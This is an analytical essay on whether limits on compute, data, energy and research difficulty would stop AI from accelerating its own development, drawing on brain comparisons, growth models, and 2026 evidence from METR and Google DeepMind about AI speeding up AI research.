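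Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need it to run experiments that test their ideas. A company may therefore use modest compute for each final training run but a very large amount for the experiments that made the run efficient.

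Forecasts based only on training compute need correcting for algorithmic progress. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits a rule to past models and estimates that an AI able to do a task that would take a person 100 years would need about 10^35 FLOP of training. Its author acknowledges that the rule mixes compute with algorithmic improvements over the same years, and that he can't separate them. The estimate holds only if compute and algorithms keep improving in the same proportion as before. If growth in the chip supply slowed but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, developers could reach the same ability with much less than 10^35 FLOP. Showing that a 10^35 FLOP training run is impossible by some date therefore doesn't rule out such an AI by then.

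Legal compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress, or about 15 months if it falls sixfold a year.

### The human brain as evidence

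A brain runs on about 20 watts. By the age of 13, a child has heard at most about 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens, while the language model Qwen3-8B trained on about 280,000 times as many. Since brains exist, no law of physics or logic prevents a mind from learning a language, a trade and some mathematics with so little power and so few words. Unlike evolution, engineers don't need to fit a mind into a skull, feed it, or restrict themselves to designs that small changes to an earlier animal could produce.

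The evidence that better algorithms can replace resources is strongest for data, because children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. Children also learn from sight, and a four-year-old's brain may have received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, close to the size of Qwen3-8B's training text. But most of that visual information can't be essential for language, since children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well. A stronger objection to the comparison is that a large language model learns far more facts than any child. Small models trained on 100 million words already do fairly well on grammar tests, and much of the additional text used to train large models teaches them facts that no single person knows.

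The case is weaker for energy. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second performs 10^13 FLOP per second. At 2 trillion FLOP per joule, that takes 5 watts, and even at a tenth of that efficiency it takes only 50. The large gap between models and brains is in learning. Thirty years of a brain's operation take about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 14 million, or 2,600 times as much. But a developer only has to train a model once to run millions of copies, whereas every human has to learn from scratch.

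Comparisons in FLOP are much less certain. In a 2020 report on the brain's computation, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross a brain's synapses each second by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, or 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over thirty years. At the top of the range, a human upbringing takes as much computation as a large training run, and the brain would be no evidence that there is a better way to use FLOP.

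Evolution also prepared humans to learn. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that simulating all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history would take about 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^15 times as much as a run of 10^26. Including that computation makes human learning seem to require an enormous amount of it. But evolution could pass on its results only through the genome, which holds at most about 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, far too many for the genome to set one by one, so a person must learn most of what they know after conception. The genome supplies a good learning system and some useful instincts, which proves that a compact recipe for fast learning exists. This doesn't show how much searching engineers would need to do to find one, though unlike evolution, they can choose which experiments to run.

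Another objection is that digital computers use a lot of energy to be exact, as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2022. For a program to give the same results on every machine, each transistor must behave exactly as designed. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own cells, so the cells can be imprecise and use little energy, but nobody can copy the knowledge to another brain, and it is lost when its owner dies. Hinton called this mortal computation.

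He is probably right that exactness takes energy, but it is less clear that digital chips must remain less efficient than brains. If a brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP per second, it is about ten times as efficient as a B200, but the estimated limit of present chip technology is 24 times the brain's efficiency. If a brain is equivalent to 10^17 FLOP per second, it is about four times as efficient as that limit. Even then, his objection would apply only to the energy each FLOP takes, and wouldn't limit how far better learning methods could reduce the number of FLOP needed.

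### How much room is left in software

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used the brain as a reference point to estimate how far software could improve. In their note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, they conclude that training could become 10^9 to 10^15 times as efficient, measured in effective compute.

Davidson and colleagues take 10^24 FLOP as the computation in a lifetime of human learning. They assume that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which implies a training run of 10^29 FLOP. If each FLOP in that run were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would use 10^5 times as much computation as a human does to learn. Matching the brain would therefore improve training efficiency by five orders of magnitude.

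They add another four to ten for doing better than the brain, a range they take from other work by Davidson and Houlden. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and most of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains have biological constraints, and people have to share knowledge through slow speech. Human ability also varies widely, which suggests that the typical brain isn't close to the best possible. The total is nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

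The assumption about GPT-6 now looks wrong, at least for the industry as a whole. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute, but most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is only two orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. The table uses this revised figure with Carlsmith's range for the brain and keeps the extra four to ten orders of magnitude.

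| Training run | Brain at 10^13 FLOP per second | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 11 to 17 orders | 9 to 15 orders | 7 to 13 orders |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 to 14 orders | 6 to 12 orders | 4 to 10 orders |

The comparison also assumes that a model and a person end up equally capable. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP knows law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. If that is equivalent to a hundred human educations, the remaining gap of two orders of magnitude disappears. But people need far fewer examples than models to learn an unfamiliar skill, so for some abilities the gap could be larger than in the table.

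The extra four to ten orders of magnitude are the least certain part of the estimate. They depend on a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, and multiplying separate advantages can exaggerate their combined effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the actual combined gain was about two-thirds as many orders of magnitude as the product of the separate gains. The same reduction would turn four to ten orders into roughly three to seven.

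Suppose that better algorithms could one day cut the computation needed to train a model by twelve orders of magnitude, from 10^29 FLOP to 10^17. One H100 could do that much computation in 100 seconds. A network with 100 billion active parameters could use it to read only about 500,000 tokens, the length of a few novels, which is far too little text to cover all of law and medicine. A much smaller or sparser network could read more, but it seems very unlikely that anyone could train a model with today's breadth of knowledge using so little computation.

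The estimate makes more sense as a claim that a future run of 10^26 FLOP could achieve what would take 10^38 FLOP with today's methods. Nobody can test that claim, because nobody can perform 10^38 FLOP for comparison. But even the smallest figure in the table, four orders of magnitude, would match the gain from ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth in the supply of new chips.

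## Do finite resources rule out self-accelerating growth?

Both sides of the debate accept that finite resources must eventually end self-accelerating growth. They disagree about whether growth would slow before AI systems became far more capable than people, or only afterwards.

### From Good to Chalmers

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

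In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption the argument depends on, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. That takes 36 years if a generation lasts six months, and six years if it lasts one month.

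If returns diminish quickly, growth soon levels off. For example, if a gain of 10% allows a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain approaches about 21.4%. Chalmers thought returns were more likely to increase. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, when an average person would design nothing important. He accepted that physics limits intelligence, but saw no reason to think humans are close to the limit. He thought the most serious obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to continue.

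### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary prediction and that its defenders haven't produced strong enough evidence for it, though he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible. The prediction is that growth will keep accelerating until machines are as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice. Steady growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, so most versions assume hyperbolic growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

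World population once grew in a similar way, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the data and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He thinks this happened because the problems got harder, not because the researchers got worse, so AIs doing research would face it as well. Growth can also run into physical limits, and a single bottleneck is enough to slow it. By Amdahl's law, a process can become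 at most ten times faster if a tenth of it can't speed up.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

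He also rejects Chalmers's example. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about later returns. His ability to design computers may also have been far above average, in which case a large difference in ability produced the large difference in results.

This last criticism is convincing, but several of the others have good replies. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, since a steady rise in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning. Thorstad asked for a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR has since offered one, the time horizon for software tasks, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This is only a partial answer, because software is only one kind of work.

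A bottleneck may also leave room for a large speed-up. Making AI research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. AI could also transform society without becoming as superior to us as we are to mice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year even if investment in chips stops growing. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, even if the best models did not improve.

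### When more researchers outweigh harder problems

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out self-accelerating growth either, because AI can increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. When they double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the workforce also doubles each time, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

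If r is 1.2, each doubling requires 78% more research than the last because ideas get harder to find, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 11% less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | If r never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 25 years | growth keeps slowing |
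| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6.3 years | infinite after 9.2 years |
| 2 | 16 days | 3.3 years | infinite after 3.4 years |

By this measure, computer chips, Thorstad's main example of falling research productivity, had an r of about 5. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind Moore's law doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. For the whole American economy, r is about 0.4, because research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at roughly 2% a year. Research productivity fell in both cases, but r is above the threshold for acceleration only for chips.

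Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed in 2025 that r for AI software would start at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The range for r extends well below 1, so the available data can't rule out a slowdown from the start.

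### A reproduction number for AI research

In reality r would change as AI improved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* therefore describes the feedback at a particular moment with a number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing and training, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

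In the basic model, R doesn't depend on the overall pace of research. Doubling the budget speeds up progress, but developers also reach the harder problems sooner. Progress can therefore be fast without being self-amplifying, and self-amplifying progress can start too slowly for anyone to notice.

The time between generations also limits growth. If improvements take τ years to lead to better research, the amplification can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ per year. With an R of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most every six months, however many researchers there are.

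The paper also proves that growth can't accelerate forever within one approach to AI if the capability that approach can reach is finite. Let x be the present level of capability and X the highest level that the current approach can reach. The model assumes that σ = β/(X − x), where β is a positive constant, so σ grows without limit as x approaches X. R therefore falls towards zero unless a grows without limit too. The proof doesn't show how high X is, and a new kind of model or a scientific breakthrough could raise X and start the acceleration again.

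In the paper's examples, X is 1, β is 2, and capability is 0 for today's AI, 0.5 for human-level AI, and 0.8 for far superhuman AI. When a is 6, R starts at 1.5, rises above 2, and falls below 1 when capability reaches two-thirds. The acceleration ends before AI becomes far superhuman, but progress is by then so fast that AI still reaches that level 2.7 years after reaching human level.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to far superhuman AI |
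|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI doesn't help) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 (R stays below 1) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24 years in the first row roughly match surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050. The other numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ, but they still show how much the results depend on the strength of the feedback.

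Feedback between companies can sustain amplification that none of them could sustain alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, together they have an R of 1.1. In the paper's scenario of open competition, three companies that learn a lot from each other go from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for companies that keep their work secret.

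Hardware separately limits what developers can deploy. In the paper's example, far superhuman AI needs a hundred times as much compute as human-level AI, and capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If capacity is twice what human-level AI needs when it arrives, the remaining 50-fold growth takes about 16 years. With an a of 3, the software is ready after 11.8 years, so hardware delays deployment by about four years. If capacity starts at eight times the requirement, there is no delay.

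If total computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of new chips does, a 50-fold increase would take a little over four years, and hardware would no longer delay the scenario with an a of 3. With an a of 15, the software would be ready in five months, but the hardware would take almost four years longer. Faster software progress makes the hardware limit more important, unless better algorithms also reduce how much computing power a superhuman system needs.

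### Do more AI researchers help without more chips?

The calculation with r assumed that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. But AI research also needs experiments, which use chips. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a million extra AI researchers might mostly wait for their turn to use them.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If the elasticity is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. Enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are.

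A common formula for research output is Y = (L^p/2 + K^p/2)^(1/p), where L is the number of researchers, K is compute, and p is 1 − 1/elasticity. L and K both start at 1 and have equal weight. The table shows how much faster research becomes when only L increases.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times as many researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | no faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
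| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted compute directly, they got 2.58. They then assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest current models, and divided each company's compute by the size of those models. This gave −0.10, which is effectively zero. Based on the same data, extra AI researchers might therefore speed up research enormously or barely help, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

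Davidson argued the same year that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop a software explosion in its early stages. Low elasticities come mostly from studies of ordinary industries, where the balance between labour and equipment changes only modestly. If the elasticity for AI were 0.71, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make progress six times faster, which he found implausible. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and catch mistakes before the experiments run. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments.

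More efficient algorithms help less if useful experiments grow along with the models. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest algorithmic gains appeared only at large scale supports the lower estimate. But an elasticity of zero is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. The true value is probably between the two estimates, which would allow a substantial speed-up on existing chips and a larger one with new chips.

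### How much growth the limits allow

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. They consider three kinds of explosion, in which AI improves software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

| What AI improves | Orders of magnitude added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology as well | 6 | 18 |
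| Chip production as well, with energy collected on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

The software figure comes from a comparison with the human brain, and the chip technology figure from Landauer's limit. For chip production, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, and collecting all the Sun's output would multiply that by about a billion.

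The energy figure for Earth is very high. AI used at most about 10 billion watts in early 2025, and 300,000 times as much is 3 × 10^15 watts. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would have to cover about half of Earth's land to supply it.

The software figure also looks somewhat high. If the starting point is a training run of 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^29, the figure falls to about 9 orders of magnitude, and the totals fall to 15, 20 and 29. Even nine orders would be a very large gain. Each tenfold increase in effective compute has recently corresponded to 16 to 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so nine would add about 150 points, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows whether this relationship would hold so far beyond the data.

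Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects hardware limits to matter much sooner. He argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the performance per dollar of graphics chips peaked around 2018. He attributes the gains since then to one-time improvements, such as faster memory and storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 doubles the speed each time, but there are few bits left to remove. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out by 2026 or 2027, and thought scaling could continue for only another year or two.

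Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) that developers were far from making full use of the hardware they already had. Some recent training runs had reached only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, while earlier runs had reached more than 40%. The models then available had been trained on older, smaller clusters than the ones companies were building, so their abilities didn't yet reflect the new hardware.

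Events since then support Fu's near-term view. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, and models improved quickly in 2026. But the efficiency gains Fu describes are limited too. Going from 20% of peak speed to 100% would be a fivefold gain, or about eight months of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Dettmers is right that shorter numbers can't keep providing gains, and his date for the end of scaling hasn't fully passed.

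Present chip technology accounts for only about two orders of magnitude in Davidson and colleagues' totals, so their forecast could hold even if Dettmers is right about chips. An explosion would then depend on how much software can improve without better hardware.

### The limits and bottlenecks in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and did the work about ten times faster. They describe four ways to get there from human-level AI: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. The groups could be millions of near-identical copies or many different specialists in something like a market.

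They think it unlikely that AI would stop improving near human level, at least when many systems work together, but they discuss several obstacles.

| Obstacle | Effect | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and complexity theory | Some tasks stay impossible or too slow | Nothing |
| The best possible use of data, set by AIXI | No system can learn from less | Nothing, although present systems are far from this limit |
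| Too little good data | Training improves models less | Practice in simulations and the real world |
| Research that needs ever more effort and money | Each advance takes longer | AI systems that do more of the research |
| Advanced systems that need much more compute | Fewer copies can run | Better chips and algorithms |
| Tasks that still need people | Human work holds up the rest | Further automation |

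Digital minds' ability to exchange huge amounts of data may also be a weakness. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they can take in and communicate so little information. A machine that can exchange far more has less need for such ideas and may not develop them. Training on human text seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

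The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose the contribution grows by 50% a year and the difficulty by 45%. After one year, research is about 3% faster, too small a change to detect. After 20 years, it is twice as fast. If the rates are swapped, it is half as fast after 20 years. Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several forecasts and revising them often.

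### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence so far is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company prepares its models less specifically for benchmarks than others do.

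METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced its start in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert the 80% estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, close to 2^0.8. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive of their models, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%.

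Lifland and colleagues now think a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027 and do better. Even their simple extrapolation of recent progress, which assumes no further acceleration, gives a date before the end of 2027. But the faster trend is only about a year old. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR looked or what it found.

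A doubling in research speed isn't enough to show that R is above 1. New tools could double the speed once without causing any further acceleration. Self-amplification would require each improvement in AI to lead to a larger one later, and one year of data from one company can't establish that.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some of the work, but that people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

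In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His statement differs in emphasis from the previous one, but both can be true. If AI research is getting harder, AI could do a large share of the work and only keep progress at its usual speed. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, since each one could contain a smaller improvement.

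Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the study attributes to reasoning models.

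METR's November update suggests that the parts of research that depend on judgement may be hardest to automate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

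Designing good tests is much of an AI researcher's work, and it is harder to train models to do this than to program, because no program can check the answer. If models remain poor at it, people will have to keep choosing what to investigate, which will limit how much research can speed up. But a weakness in today's models is a poor basis for a long-term forecast, and even without good judgement, AI can speed up the programming and analysis that take much of a researcher's time.
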